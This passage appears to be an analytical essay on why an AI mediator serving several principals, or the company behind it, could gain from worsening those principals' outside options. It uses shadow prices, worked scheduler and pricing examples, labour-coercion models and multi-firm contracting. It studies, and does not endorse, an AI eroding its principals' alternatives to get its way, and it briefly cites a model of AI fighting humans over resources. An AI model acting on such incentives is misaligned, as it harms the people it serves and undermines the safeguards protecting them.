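# Incentives for an AI mediator or its provider to degrade principals' alternatives

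## What are a participation constraint and a fallback?

An AI system can act for several people or organisations at once. It might fix meeting times for a team, split a shared budget, or propose the terms of a deal to both sides. Some of its choices will suit one party better than another. An obvious safeguard is a rule that each party must end up at least as well off as it would be without the system, which economists call a participation constraint. But if whoever checks the rule compares each party's outcome with what it could get elsewhere today, the rule becomes easier to meet as a party's alternatives get worse. The rule could therefore give the system, or the company behind it, an incentive to make those alternatives worse.

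### The terms

An AI system's *principals* are the people or organisations whose interests it exists to serve. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the word this way, with examples such as office software controlled by a whole team, instead of a personal assistant for each member, and household robots that serve a family. The *mediator* is the AI system that chooses or proposes outcomes for the principals. The *provider* is the company or public body that builds, runs and charges for the mediator.

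A mediator owes something to every party, and a participation constraint is one way to write down the minimum it owes them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) deals instead with partisan agents, such as one that phones a company to dispute a customer's bill. That agent owes its loyalty to the customer, and the person who answers has to look after their own interests.

Write u_i(x) for what outcome x is worth to principal i, and b_i for the least that the rule allows principal i to get. The participation constraint is then

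u_i(x) ≥ b_i, for every principal i.

The number b_i is the *baseline*. A separate number, d_i, is the *fallback*: what principal i would in fact get by refusing the mediator or walking away from it. (Economists usually say "outside option". Negotiators say BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".)

The two numbers are easy to confuse because textbook treatments rarely need to separate them. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences to that year's economics prize, says only that taking part should make no agent worse off. In a one-off auction, this clearly means worse off than staying at home. But when people use a service every day for years, the value of going without it may have changed since they signed up.

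The fallback, d_i, depends on actual circumstances, whatever the contract says. It drops when a rival service shuts down, or when the only employee who could do the job by hand retires. The baseline, b_i, is a rule that somebody chose. It could be a figure fixed on the day of signing, a floor set by a regulator, or the fallback at the time of checking. The last version, which sets b_i equal to the current d_i, causes the trouble.

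Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, state their choice of baseline explicitly. Their mediator announces a course of action for every player, together with payments that sum to zero. Each player either accepts the whole offer and is bound by it, or declines. The baseline is the player's minimax payoff, meaning the most it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma example, two cooperators get 0.6 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player whose opponent defects can get at most 0.2, by defecting too, so the baseline is 0.2. They call the minimax baseline pessimistic but defend it because a player who declines does not know what the others want, and so cannot predict what they will do next. That is reasonable, but in many games the others would have no reason to be so harsh. The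 player's true fallback is then higher than the baseline, and an offer can satisfy the participation constraint even though the player would do better to decline it.

In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is the set of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement payoff, which can be much worse than never having met the other party. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humanity and AI as two bargainers. Humans had a payoff of about 0.63 before AI existed, and they lose some fraction of it if bargaining fails, because the AI can fight them or outbid them for land and energy. If that fraction is a quarter, the human disagreement payoff is about 0.47, and humans would accept a deal worth 0.5 even though it leaves them worse off than before AI.

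A fallback can be real and still have no effect on the deal, so it can't simply be used as the disagreement point. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) criticises that habit as naive. Suppose two people are splitting 10, and one of them could leave and get 3 elsewhere. The standard formula, with disagreement payoffs of 3 for that person and 0 for the other, gives the person 3 plus half of the remaining 7, which is 6.5. But if the two would have split the money evenly anyway, the threat to leave is empty, because the person would be giving up 5 to get 3, and the split stays at 5 each. On this strategic analysis, the fallback matters only if the person would otherwise take it. In the paper's experiment, the strategic prediction performed well against the standard formula's.

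### Two principals and a scheduler

Most of what follows uses one small example. Principals A and B share an AI scheduler. It can choose plan X, worth 10 to A and 2 to B, or plan Y, worth 6 to A and 5 to B. It can also choose at random, picking X with probability p and Y otherwise, and each principal values a lottery at its average payoff. Without the scheduler, A would get 2 and B would get 4, perhaps because B still employs a competent office manager. These payoffs are their fallbacks, and for now each principal's baseline equals its fallback.

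| Option | Worth to A | Worth to B | Does A accept? | Does B accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Plan Y | 6 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery: X with probability p, otherwise Y | 6 + 4p | 5 − 3p | Yes | Only if p is at most 1/3 |
| No scheduler (fallback) | 2 | 4 | | |

A never gets less than 6 from the scheduler, so A accepts anything. B turns down X and also a coin toss between the plans, which is worth 3.5 to B. When p is exactly 1/3, B gets 4 whether it accepts or refuses, which counts as acceptance under the inequality.

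A participation constraint is *binding* when it stops the mediator from choosing something it ranks higher, so whoever runs a mechanism has some reason to prefer participants who cannot refuse. Economists knew well before AI mediators existed that someone loses out when participation constraints bind. The Academy's paper recounts a result that Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972. In a standard exchange economy where people have private information about what they want, no mechanism can make truthful reporting everyone's dominant strategy, satisfy the participation constraint, and also reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet later found a fully efficient scheme for paying for public goods under a weaker truthfulness condition, but it works only if taking part is compulsory, because some people would rather stay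 out once they know their own preferences. In the Academy's historical example, French villages required unanimity before enclosing fields or draining marshes and English villages did not, which may partly explain why English farm productivity grew faster between 1600 and 1800.

### Where the constraint appears in work on shared AI

The idea entered AI research through the question of who would control a jointly owned machine. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together, or a couple deciding whether to buy a household robot. If they cannot agree on how the machine should weigh their wishes, each side gets its own machine, which for the nations could mean an arms race.

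Critch's main result concerns *Pareto optimal* policies, which cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when the players share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch proves that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. The machine must calculate each player's expected utility from that player's own beliefs, and over time give more weight to whichever player better predicted what the machine observes.

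In the illustration, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Each therefore expects a value of 27 from a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, compared with 20 from an even split. The shifting weights produce this behaviour. Both weights start at one half. Seeing red multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, leaving 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10.

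The theorem contains no participation constraint. Critch lists this as an open problem called "BATNA dominance". Each player has a best alternative that she expects if the other will not cooperate, and an acceptable policy must leave both players above it. Pareto optimality does not guarantee this, since a policy that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 is also Pareto optimal. Every option the scheduler has is Pareto optimal, including plan X. If A has a weight of 3/7 and B has a weight of 4/7, both plans and every lottery between them score the same, so the weights don't determine which to pick. Only plan Y and the lotteries with p up to 1/3 satisfy both principals.

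Critch rates BATNA dominance the easiest of six open problems. A later problem on the list is that Alice might exaggerate her fallback to win more weight in the machine's decisions. The list takes the fallbacks themselves as given, so it doesn't include the problem of a machine or its maker actually making a player's fallback worse.

The later paper with Russell omits the explicit condition but keeps a market version of it, in which people will switch from individual to shared systems only if sharing is attractive enough. Critch and Russell also add the caveat that the principals must still be willing to honour the contract after the optimal policy settles their bets. Bob expected 27 when he signed, but he gets nothing once the cake turns out red. A participation constraint can therefore hold at signing and fail a day later, so the rule needs to specify both the baseline and when to check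 the constraint.

Research on current assistants mostly omits the participation constraint. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, under hard constraints on authority (a junior employee's request may not override a conflicting one from the boss) and access to private information. None of these constraints requires that a user do at least as well as she would without the assistant. The closest is a meeting-scheduling test in which the chosen time must suit every required attendee. Each attendee can veto a time when she is unavailable, but the test doesn't compare her outcome with her fallback.

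Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), argued for mediation at an earlier point, when each party picks the AI agent that will act for it. Their mediators (which need not be AI systems) can ban certain choices, pay for others, recommend combinations, or control what the parties know. In one example, two parties choose bargaining agents, and the second party can add a market-price tool that shifts bargaining power its way. Without mediation, both choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz present this as an improvement because the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses 0.05. A participation constraint with the unmediated payoff as its baseline would have blocked the ban.

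They accept that a party who does well without mediation may lose by it, and they suggest "Pareto-improvement requirements" as one possible response. The optimisation problem they solve, for a mediator that recommends models and hands out vouchers, has *obedience* constraints, under which no party gains by ignoring a recommendation it has received, but no Pareto-improvement requirement. Obedience constraints compare choices inside the mediated arrangement, while a participation constraint compares the arrangement with its absence. A mediator can therefore satisfy the obedience constraints and still leave somebody worse off than before it arrived.

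### Whose incentive?

The phrase "the system's incentive" conflates the incentives of at least three actors. The AI system ranks outcomes by whatever objective its training has produced, and that objective may not include revenue. The provider wants paying customers and can change prices, contracts and product features without the AI system doing anything. The third actor is any principal with enough influence to steer the mediator against the other principals.

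The provider's interest in the recommendation is clearest when it also sells what the mediator recommends. Madmon and Tennenholtz use data on bargaining between language models to construct a case in which a platform restricts both parties to one company's models. They estimate that this raises total welfare by about 11%, provided the platform also excludes one outdated model made by that company. If that model is available, the parties can settle into an outcome worse than having no restriction. They point out that a platform hosting such interactions often supplies the models too. Such a provider might impose the same restriction to increase its sales, whether or not welfare rose.

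*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, gives a small example of a steering principal. Players may delegate their move to a mediator or act for themselves. One player proposes the mediator, the players approve it by vote, and its rule specifies what it will do for each number of players who delegate. The player who drafts the rule therefore also proposes how the mediator will treat anyone who doesn't delegate. In the scheduler example, the principal with a reason to steer is A, who likes X best and cannot have it while B is able to refuse.

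These roles overlap in practice. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude counts Anthropic among Claude's principals, alongside the businesses that build on the model and the end users. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that several parties can have a legitimate say in what an agent does, from the company that built it to the person using it, and that they may want different things. Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the bargain is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. The distinction between an AI and its provider affects which remedies work. A provider can still charge B a heavy fee to leave even if its scheduler has been trained never to interfere with B's office manager, and banning exit fees won't stop a scheduler that has learned to make the office manager redundant.

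## When does a mediator gain from a worse fallback?

B can insist on at least 4 points because B could get 4 points without the scheduler. Suppose B's office manager resigns, leaving B able to get only 2 points alone. If the participation constraint compares each payoff with the current fallback, the scheduler can now choose plan X, which B would have refused before the resignation. Whether the scheduler gains depends on what it maximises, and a standard result in optimisation gives the size of any gain.

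### The price of a constraint

Let W(x) be the score that the mediator's objective assigns to outcome x. The score could be the sum of the principals' payoffs, the provider's revenue, or anything else that ranks outcomes. Write d for the full list of fallbacks. The mediator looks for the highest-scoring outcome that every principal accepts, and V(d) is that outcome's score:

V(d) = the maximum of W(x), subject to u_i(x) ≥ d_i for every principal i.

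Lowering a fallback can add outcomes to the acceptable set but never removes any. So if W doesn't depend on the fallbacks, lowering one either raises V(d) or leaves it unchanged.

To measure the rise, give each constraint a price. Take the amount by which principal i's payoff exceeds its fallback, multiply it by a number λ_i (zero or positive), and add the results for all principals to the score:

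L(x) = W(x) + Σ λ_i [u_i(x) − d_i].

With the right prices, the best acceptable outcome also maximises L, and L equals V(d) there. Now lower d_i by a tiny amount. The mediator will adjust x a little, but x was already at the top of L, where the surface is flat, so the adjustment changes L by practically nothing. Only the direct effect of d_i inside the bracket remains:

dV/dd_i = −λ_i.

Lowering principal i's fallback by a small amount raises the mediator's best score by λ_i times that amount. The formula is a case of the envelope theorem, and λ_i is the *shadow price* of principal i's constraint. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the formula in *Convex Optimization* for problems in which such prices exist and V has a well-defined slope. They also show that λ_i is zero whenever the mediator's choice leaves principal i strictly above its fallback. Milgrom and Segal (2002) proved in *Envelope Theorems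 for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that the traditional envelope formula holds for any set of choices if V has a slope at the point in question.

Suppose next that the mediator can push the fallback down itself. Let g be the amount of degradation, so that the fallback becomes d_i − g, and let c(g) be its cost, measured in the same units as the score. The cost might include effort, legal risk or lost goodwill. The mediator picks g to make V(d_i − g) − c(g) as large as possible. One more unit of g earns λ_i and costs c'(g), the cost of the next unit, so the mediator continues until

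c'(g) = λ_i,

where λ_i is the shadow price at the lowered fallback. (If the price rises as the fallback drops, this rule can mislead, and the mediator has to compare the total gain with the total cost.)

λ_i also measures the mediator's incentive to withhold help. A mediator that helped principal i keep or improve its fallback would lose λ_i for each unit of improvement. For example, a scheduler that offered to train B's next office manager would lower the best score it could achieve.

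### A scheduler that maximises the total

Suppose the scheduler charges nothing, favors neither principal, and is scored on the sum of A's and B's payoffs. Plan X gives a total of 12 and plan Y gives 11, so the scheduler would always pick X if B let it. With a fallback of 4, B accepts X at most a third of the time. The scheduler therefore picks X a third of the time and Y otherwise, for an average total of 11.33.

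| B's fallback | Chance of plan X | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 7.33 | 4 | 11.33 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 8.67 | 3 | 11.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Each one-point drop in B's fallback lets the scheduler add 1/3 to the probability of plan X. A's payoff then rises by 1.33 and B's falls by 1, so the total rises by 0.33. The shadow price of B's participation constraint is therefore 1/3 for any fallback between 2 and 5. If the fallback falls from 4 to 2, B's payoff also falls from 4 to 2, and the scheduler still satisfies the constraint exactly.

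With an illustrative cost of c(g) = g²/4, the marginal cost of degradation is g/2. Setting g/2 equal to 1/3 gives g = 2/3. The scheduler would lower B's fallback to 3.33 and raise the total to 11.56, at a cost of 0.11. This leaves it with a small net gain of 0.11, even though it has no selfish interest.

Degradation defeats the purpose of B's veto, even though it raises the total. The participation constraint was meant to stop the scheduler from sacrificing B whenever A gained slightly more, and degradation lets the scheduler do that. Someone who cared only about the total would have had no reason to give B a veto. Degradation also leaves the pair worse off if the scheduler breaks down, since they then get 2 + 2 = 4 between them instead of 2 + 4 = 6.

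Shadow prices describe small changes, so they can mislead in either direction when the change is large. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, in the problems they treat, the price times the size of the change is an upper limit on the gain. By this limit, lowering B's fallback from 4 to 1 could add at most 1 to the total. It adds only 0.67, because the scheduler already plays X every time once the fallback falls to 2.

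If the scheduler can't use lotteries, an auditor can make the opposite error. The scheduler must then choose Y as long as B's fallback is above 2, and it switches to X at 2. An auditor who tested a small drop from 4 would find no gain, even though a drop of 2 points would raise the total from 11 to 12. V jumps at 2 instead of changing gradually, so anyone looking for the incentive has to compare whole outcomes.

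### A score that contains the fallbacks

Some objectives include the fallbacks directly. The *Nash product*, which John Nash introduced as a solution to bargaining problems, multiplies the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Suppose the scheduler maximises this product and someone sets the disagreement payoffs to the current fallbacks.

With fallbacks of 2 for A and 4 for B, plan Y scores (6 − 2) × (5 − 4) = 4. Any shift towards plan X reduces B's small gain over its fallback and lowers the product, so the scheduler chooses Y. If B's fallback drops to 2, plan Y scores (6 − 2) × (5 − 2) = 12 and is still the best choice. The score has tripled, but A still gets 6 and B still gets 5, and the only change for B is that it has less protection if the scheduler fails.

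The constraint was slack throughout, since B was getting 5 against a fallback of 4 or less. So λ_B was zero, and a check for binding constraints would have missed the incentive to lower B's fallback. That incentive comes from the objective, which multiplies B's gain by A's. Because A's gain is 4, each point taken off B's fallback adds 1 to B's measured gain and 4 to the score. Anyone who used this score to judge how much value the scheduler creates would record a large improvement.

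If B's fallback drops below 2, B also gets less from the deal itself. At a fallback of 1, the product is highest when the scheduler plays X one time in six. B then gets 4.5 instead of 5, and the score reaches 16.33.

### A provider that charges a fee

Suppose a service is worth 10 to a user whose fallback is 4. The user will pay any fee that leaves at least 4, so the highest fee is 6. If the fallback falls to 2, the highest fee rises to 8. The provider collects every unit the user loses, so the shadow price is 1, three times the total-maximising scheduler's. The provider would therefore spend up to 2 to lower the fallback from 4 to 2, while the scheduler would spend at most 0.67.

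The provider can charge 6 only if it knows the user's fallback and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the two instead split the surplus equally, the fee is half of 10 − 4, or 3. With the lower fallback, it is half of 10 − 2, or 4, so the provider gains 1 instead of 2. In general, a provider that captures a share θ of the surplus gains θ for each unit by which the fallback drops. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) uses the same arithmetic for plantation wages. In its model, a worker's wage is (1 − θ) times the value of the work plus θ times what the worker could earn elsewhere.

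The equal-split figure treats the fallback as a disagreement point, a practice that Binmore and colleagues criticised. On their analysis, the user would get 5 from an even split whether the fallback is 4 or 2, so the fee stays at 5 and the provider gains nothing by lowering the fallback. If the fallback is 6, the user can credibly threaten to leave, so the user keeps 6 and the fee is 4. The provider then gains one unit for each unit of degradation until the fallback reaches 5, and nothing after that. So a provider facing a determined bargainer gains only from degrading alternatives worth more to the user than an even split, and can gain most from degrading the best ones.

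In *The role of optimal threats in auction design*, Figueroa and Skreta (2009) study a revenue-maximising seller who can choose the buyers' outside options and use them as threats. They show that the available threats can change who receives the object as well as the price. The seller's best auction is sometimes efficient and sometimes sells the object more often than is efficient.

### The labour coercion model

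The most developed treatment of paying to worsen another person's fallback is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), which models forced labour. It starts from the idea that coercion makes workers accept terms they would otherwise reject. Michael Chwe's earlier model of slavery let the employer punish workers but kept the worker's outside option fixed, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the employer lower it.

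In their model an employer meets a worker and chooses a quantity of "guns", g, at a cost of ηχ(g). Guns stand for any coercive tool, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. The function χ(g) rises ever more steeply with g, and η is a number that measures how expensive coercion is, which depends largely on law and technology. The employer also offers a contract with a wage or punishment for each possible result. If the worker refuses, she gets

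ū − g,

where ū is what she could get elsewhere if nobody interfered. One can picture the employer hurting her by g before she escapes. In equilibrium she accepts, so the employer buys the guns but only the threat operates.

A worker who accepts chooses her effort, a, which is the probability that the project succeeds. The employer sees the result but not the effort, so the employer must motivate her by making success better for her than failure. She has no wealth, so the employer can't fine her for failure. The employer can punish her physically, however, and in the model this doesn't reduce the employer's payoff. Under the best contract, the employer pays her only if the project succeeds and punishes her only if it fails.

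The wage after success works out as m(a) + ū − g. Here m(a) collects the terms that depend only on effort, and it reflects both her toil and the need to motivate her. Write R for the sale value of a successful project. The employer's expected profit is then

a [R − m(a) − ū + g] − ηχ(g).

One more unit of guns cuts the wage after success by one unit. The employer pays that wage with probability a, so the expected saving is a. The employer buys guns until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

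ηχ'(g) = a, or χ'(g) = a/η.

This is the rule c'(g) = λ_i again, with the worker's effort as the shadow price. Coercion and effort are therefore *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. An employer who wants hard work expects to pay the success wage often, and so saves more from each unit that guns take off that wage. For example, if η is 1 and χ(g) is g²/2, then g equals a, so an employer who induces an effort of 0.6 instead of 0.5 buys 0.6 units of guns instead of 0.5.

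A better outside option reduces coercion for the same reason. Although a higher ū gives the employer more to push down, it also makes each success more expensive, so the employer settles for less effort. With fewer successes to pay for, the employer saves less by using guns and buys fewer of them. The worker's payoff, ū − g, therefore rises by more than ū does.

Through the same channel, more productive employers induce more effort and so coerce more, which leaves a coerced worker better off with a less productive employer. A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. It may raise the price of output, which encourages coercion, but it may also raise wages outside the coercive sector, which discourages it. Another coercive employer may also catch a worker who escapes, so widespread coercion lowers every worker's outside option and gives each employer reason to coerce more.

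#### The welfare loss

Coercion always lowers the sum of the employer's and worker's payoffs in this model. For example, if effort stays at 0.5 under the cost function above, half a unit of guns lowers the worker's payoff by 0.5. The employer saves 0.25 in expected wages and spends 0.125 on guns, for a net gain of 0.125, so their combined payoff falls by 0.375.

Part of the loss is the price of the guns, and the rest is the extra punishment. After a success the worker receives 0.5 less, which the employer keeps, but after a failure she suffers 0.5 more punishment, which benefits nobody. The total still falls when effort can adjust. When guns are cheap enough, the employer even pushes effort past the point where the extra output is worth the extra toil. High output on slave plantations is therefore not evidence that slavery was efficient, which is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reply to the historians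 Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman.

#### What workers do about it

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let workers invest before the employer buys guns. A worker who improves her outside option benefits from both the better option and the reduced coercion, so she invests more in it than she would without coercion. Skills that raise her productivity mainly in her current job lead the employer to coerce her more, so she invests too little in them and may even have reason to sabotage the employer's equipment. Employers prefer investments that raise productivity on the job by more than they raise the worker's prospects elsewhere, and coercion strengthens that preference.

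### What carries over to a service without force

In the model's basic calculation, the employer gains because refusing work has become less attractive, and the wage bill is the same whether the cause is a beating or the lack of anywhere else to go. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, a column on the research by Dippel and colleagues, separates coercion that punishes workers from coercion that only worsens their alternatives. The second kind is the closer parallel to an AI service. A user's alternatives can also worsen without any hostile act, as when skills fade through disuse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) treats this loss of skill as a switching cost that people face when they leave.

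Evidence from the Caribbean suggests that people with enough power act on the incentive. Dippel and colleagues studied 14 British sugar colonies from the end of slavery in 1838 to 1913. Planters no longer owned their workers, but they could use laws, courts and police to keep freed people from farming for themselves. In the model, planters gain from forcing independent farmers onto worse land because workers who quit the plantations would have to farm there too.

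Plantations declined at different speeds, largely because of differences in terrain and hurricanes. VoxEU reports that halving the plantations' economic power raised farm wages by 60%, even though the plantations were the main employers, and that reduced coercion explains about three-quarters of the effect. The coercion measure is rough because the researchers had consistent figures only for imprisonment in general, which includes people jailed for reasons unrelated to land or work. Still, the rise in wages is hard to explain by demand for labour, which was falling at the time.

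Some of the theory depends on force, or at least on the setting. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, better outside options reduce coercion only because effort is hidden and the worker can't pay fines. They note that without either of those features, the shadow price would be fixed at 1 and the amount of coercion would not depend on the outside option. A provider with a single user and a take-it-or-leave-it fee is in that position. It gains one unit per unit of degradation whether the user starts with a good fallback or a bad one, and a user who invests in a better fallback doesn't reduce the degradation.

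A provider again gains from a worse fallback when it has many potential customers and charges them all the same fee. Suppose people's values for the service are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and everyone has a fallback of 4. The provider's revenue-maximizing fee is then 3. The three people in ten who value the service at 7 or more join, and revenue averages 0.90 per person in the market. If everyone's fallback falls to 2, the revenue-maximizing fee rises to 4, four people in ten join, and average revenue rises to 1.60.

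The shadow price here is the share of people who pay. When everyone's fallback falls by a small unit, the provider can add a unit to the fee without losing a customer, so it collects one more unit from each of them. That share plays the part that effort plays in the coercion model. Better fallbacks mean fewer customers, and fewer customers make degradation less profitable. The reverse is less comfortable: the shadow price rises from 0.3 to 0.4 as the fallback falls from 4 to 2, so a provider that has already worsened its users' alternatives has more reason to continue. (The upper limit from Boyd and Vandenberghe doesn't apply to this pricing problem. It would cap the gain at 0.60, and the provider actually gains 0.70.)

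The welfare loss carries over only in part. With one user and a take-it-or-leave-it fee, degradation moves money from the user to the provider, and the only waste is the cost of degrading. In the scheduler example, it raises their total payoff before costs. With many customers, it does serious damage because people who never join lose their alternatives too. In the example, the average person's payoff falls by 1.65, from 4.45 to 2.80, while the provider gains 0.70. A provider that drives local office managers out of business harms everyone who might have hired one, whereas the guns in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model threaten only the worker who refuses that employer.

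Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume that employers don't compete for workers, who arrive by capture or deception or are tied to the land. Most software companies do compete for users. If a rival offers the same service, worth 10, for a fee of 1, the user's fallback is 9, and making the office manager worse doesn't lower it. The provider would have to weaken the rival's offer. According to VoxEU, firms in many modern labour markets may be unable to reduce a worker's outside options, and the same could be true of many AI services.

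The prediction about investment also depends on how much control the provider has. A coerced worker invests heavily in her outside option because her employer's guns reduce its value but don't eliminate it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which platforms control whether a user's AI agent can access them. If bargaining breaks down, the user and the agent together get nothing, however much they have invested. They therefore invest no more, and often less, than they would if the user controlled access.

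### When the incentive is zero

A's constraint never binds, so its shadow price is zero and a total-maximising scheduler gains nothing by making A's alternatives worse. It also gains nothing by pushing B's fallback below 2, because at 2 it already plays X every time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their model needs punishments to keep the worker's participation constraint binding, and that if the constraint were slack, using guns to lower her outside option would achieve nothing. A scheduler whose objective contains the fallbacks, like the Nash product above, can gain from worsening them even when the constraint is slack.

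Side payments can stop a principal's fallback from restricting which plan the scheduler chooses. Suppose that A can pay B, as in the mediated games of Liu and colleagues. The scheduler can then always choose plan X and have A pay B 2 points, leaving A with 8 and B with 4. The total is 12 whatever B's fallback is, within limits, so the scheduler no longer gains from degrading it. A provider that charges for the service still gains, because the most it could collect from the two principals together rises from 12 − 6 = 6 with the original fallbacks to 12 − 4 = 8 if B's falls to 2.

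A mediator also has no reason to degrade a fallback if doing so costs more than it gains. It is enough to check the first unit if the shadow price never rises, and the cost of each further unit never falls, as the fallback drops. Otherwise a provider may lose on the first unit and still profit from going further. In the many-customer example, lowering the fallback by one unit earns 0.325 and lowering it by two earns 0.70, so at a flat cost of 0.34 per unit, one unit loses 0.015 and two make 0.02. A penalty of half a point for each point of lost fallback would deter the total-maximising scheduler if it can use lotteries, because its shadow price is then at most 1/3. The penalty would not deter the provider that gains a full point. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model assumes that the first small amount of coercion costs almost nothing, so employers always use some. An extension adds a fixed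 cost, such as the cost of breaking a law. Employers then either avoid coercion or use a substantial amount, and they are more likely to avoid it when workers have good outside options. A fixed cost above 0.67 would completely deter the scheduler with lotteries, because it could never gain more than that from B's original position.

In the remaining case, the objective counts the lost fallback in full. An employer who valued the worker's payoff as much as profit would buy no guns, since each unit lowers the worker's payoff by 1 and saves the employer only a, which is less than 1. Dippel and colleagues get a similar result when the government gives planters' profits the same weight as everyone else's income. The planters' gain from lower wages then offsets the workers' loss, but coercion still wastes resources, so the best level of coercion is zero.

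The scheduler, however, gains from lowering B's fallback even though it weights both payoffs equally, because A receives 1.33 points for each point that B gives up. To remove the incentive, the objective has to value B's fallback separately, as something that belongs to B even when B isn't using it. If the scheduler lost one point for each point of B's fallback that it destroyed, lowering the fallback from 4 to 2 would gain it 0.67 points and incur a penalty of 2. The penalty needed depends on the weights in the objective. If the scheduler counted A's payoff double, the shadow price of B's constraint would be 5/3, and a penalty of one point would no longer deter it.

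## How does signing up some principals weaken the others?

A penalty for degrading a principal's fallback works only if somebody can identify the act that degraded it. With several principals there may be no such act, since one principal's fallback can get worse simply because another signed up.

Signing up some principals weakens the others' alternatives whenever those alternatives depend partly on other people taking part. When a trader moves to an AI marketplace, the traders who still deal by phone have one fewer partner. When firms stop hiring translators, some translators leave the trade, and firms that still want one have fewer to choose from, even if no translator has lost any skill. A shared archive also stays useful only while people keep adding to it.

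The programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow is a common example. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that ChatGPT's release reduced activity there by 25% within six months, relative to counterparts in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the decline would look the same if the reasoning had moved into private chats, company wikis and training data instead of disappearing. Whether it moved or disappeared matters a good deal for how much people know in total, but less for the fallback of a programmer who wants to manage without a chatbot, since she can't search other people's private chats.

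A mediator in this position doesn't have to sabotage anything. Signing up customers is its ordinary business, so the degradation costs it nothing extra.

### Three firms and a mediator

Suppose three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, trade with each other directly. An AI mediator offers to take over their trading, and a firm that joins stops dealing with those outside. Each firm's fallback, which is what it gets by staying outside, is 1 plus the number of other firms still outside. With everyone outside, each firm gets 3, for a total of 9. The mediator earns 2.4 from each firm it signs, before paying that firm.

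The mediator starts with Ash and pays it 3, its current fallback. Birch now has only Cedar left to trade with, so its fallback is 2 and the mediator pays it 2. Cedar then has no one left to trade with and accepts 1. The mediator earns 7.2 and pays out 6, so it keeps 1.2. If the fallbacks had stayed where they started, it would have had to pay 9, more than it earns.

Every contract satisfied its participation constraint when it was signed, but Ash's payment of 3 is safe only if the contract fixes it. If the baseline follows the current fallback, the mediator can cut Ash's payment to 1 at the next renewal, because a firm that leaves by itself has nobody to trade with. The three firms then get 3 between them.

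### Firms that look ahead

Birch's fallback of 2 was not very secure because it depended on Cedar staying out. If Birch refuses, the mediator can pay Cedar 2 instead and still gain 0.4, which would leave Birch alone with 1. If Birch expects this, it accepts 1 immediately, and Cedar then does the same.

Ash is in a stronger position. If Ash refuses, Birch will also hold out for 3, because it knows that if it refused too, the mediator would have to pay Cedar 3 and would give up. Paying Birch 3 would lose the mediator 0.6, and it could recover only 0.4 by signing Cedar for 2, so it would give up and all three firms would keep their 3. The mediator therefore has to pay Ash the full 3. The payments are 3, 1 and 1, or 5 in all, so the mediator keeps 2.2, and the firms as a group are worse off than if they had not looked ahead.

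A more productive mediator would pay them less still. If it earned 3.5 per firm, it could afford to sign any firm at the full fallback of 3, so Ash couldn't stop it by refusing. Each firm would expect to end up alone and would settle for 1. (The total would then be 10.5, which beats 9, but the firms would get only 3 of it.)

Economists who study this problem call the party offering contracts (here, the mediator) "the principal" and those who receive the offers (here, the principals) "agents". *Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) analyses a single mediator facing several principals whose fallbacks are better when more of them have not signed up. The analysis rules out coordination failure, so the principals' losses must have another cause.

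If the mediator can approach each principal only once, the unique equilibrium has two phases. The mediator first makes simultaneous offers to a group of principals, on good but unequal terms. It then approaches the rest one at a time, with offers that drop abruptly to near the lowest fallback. In the example, Ash got the good offer and the other two the poor ones.

Refusing and waiting is a partial defence if the mediator can come back with new offers. Several equilibria then exist, and in some of them the principals can hold the mediator off, but only for a finite time. The working-paper version, *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), adds that the longest possible delay grows without limit as the principals care more about the future. But more patient principals also care more about the years after they give in. Their average payoff over time, weighted by how much each period matters to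 them, therefore stays below the payoff of remaining free, and the gap doesn't shrink to zero even as their patience grows.

### Why the mediator signs too many

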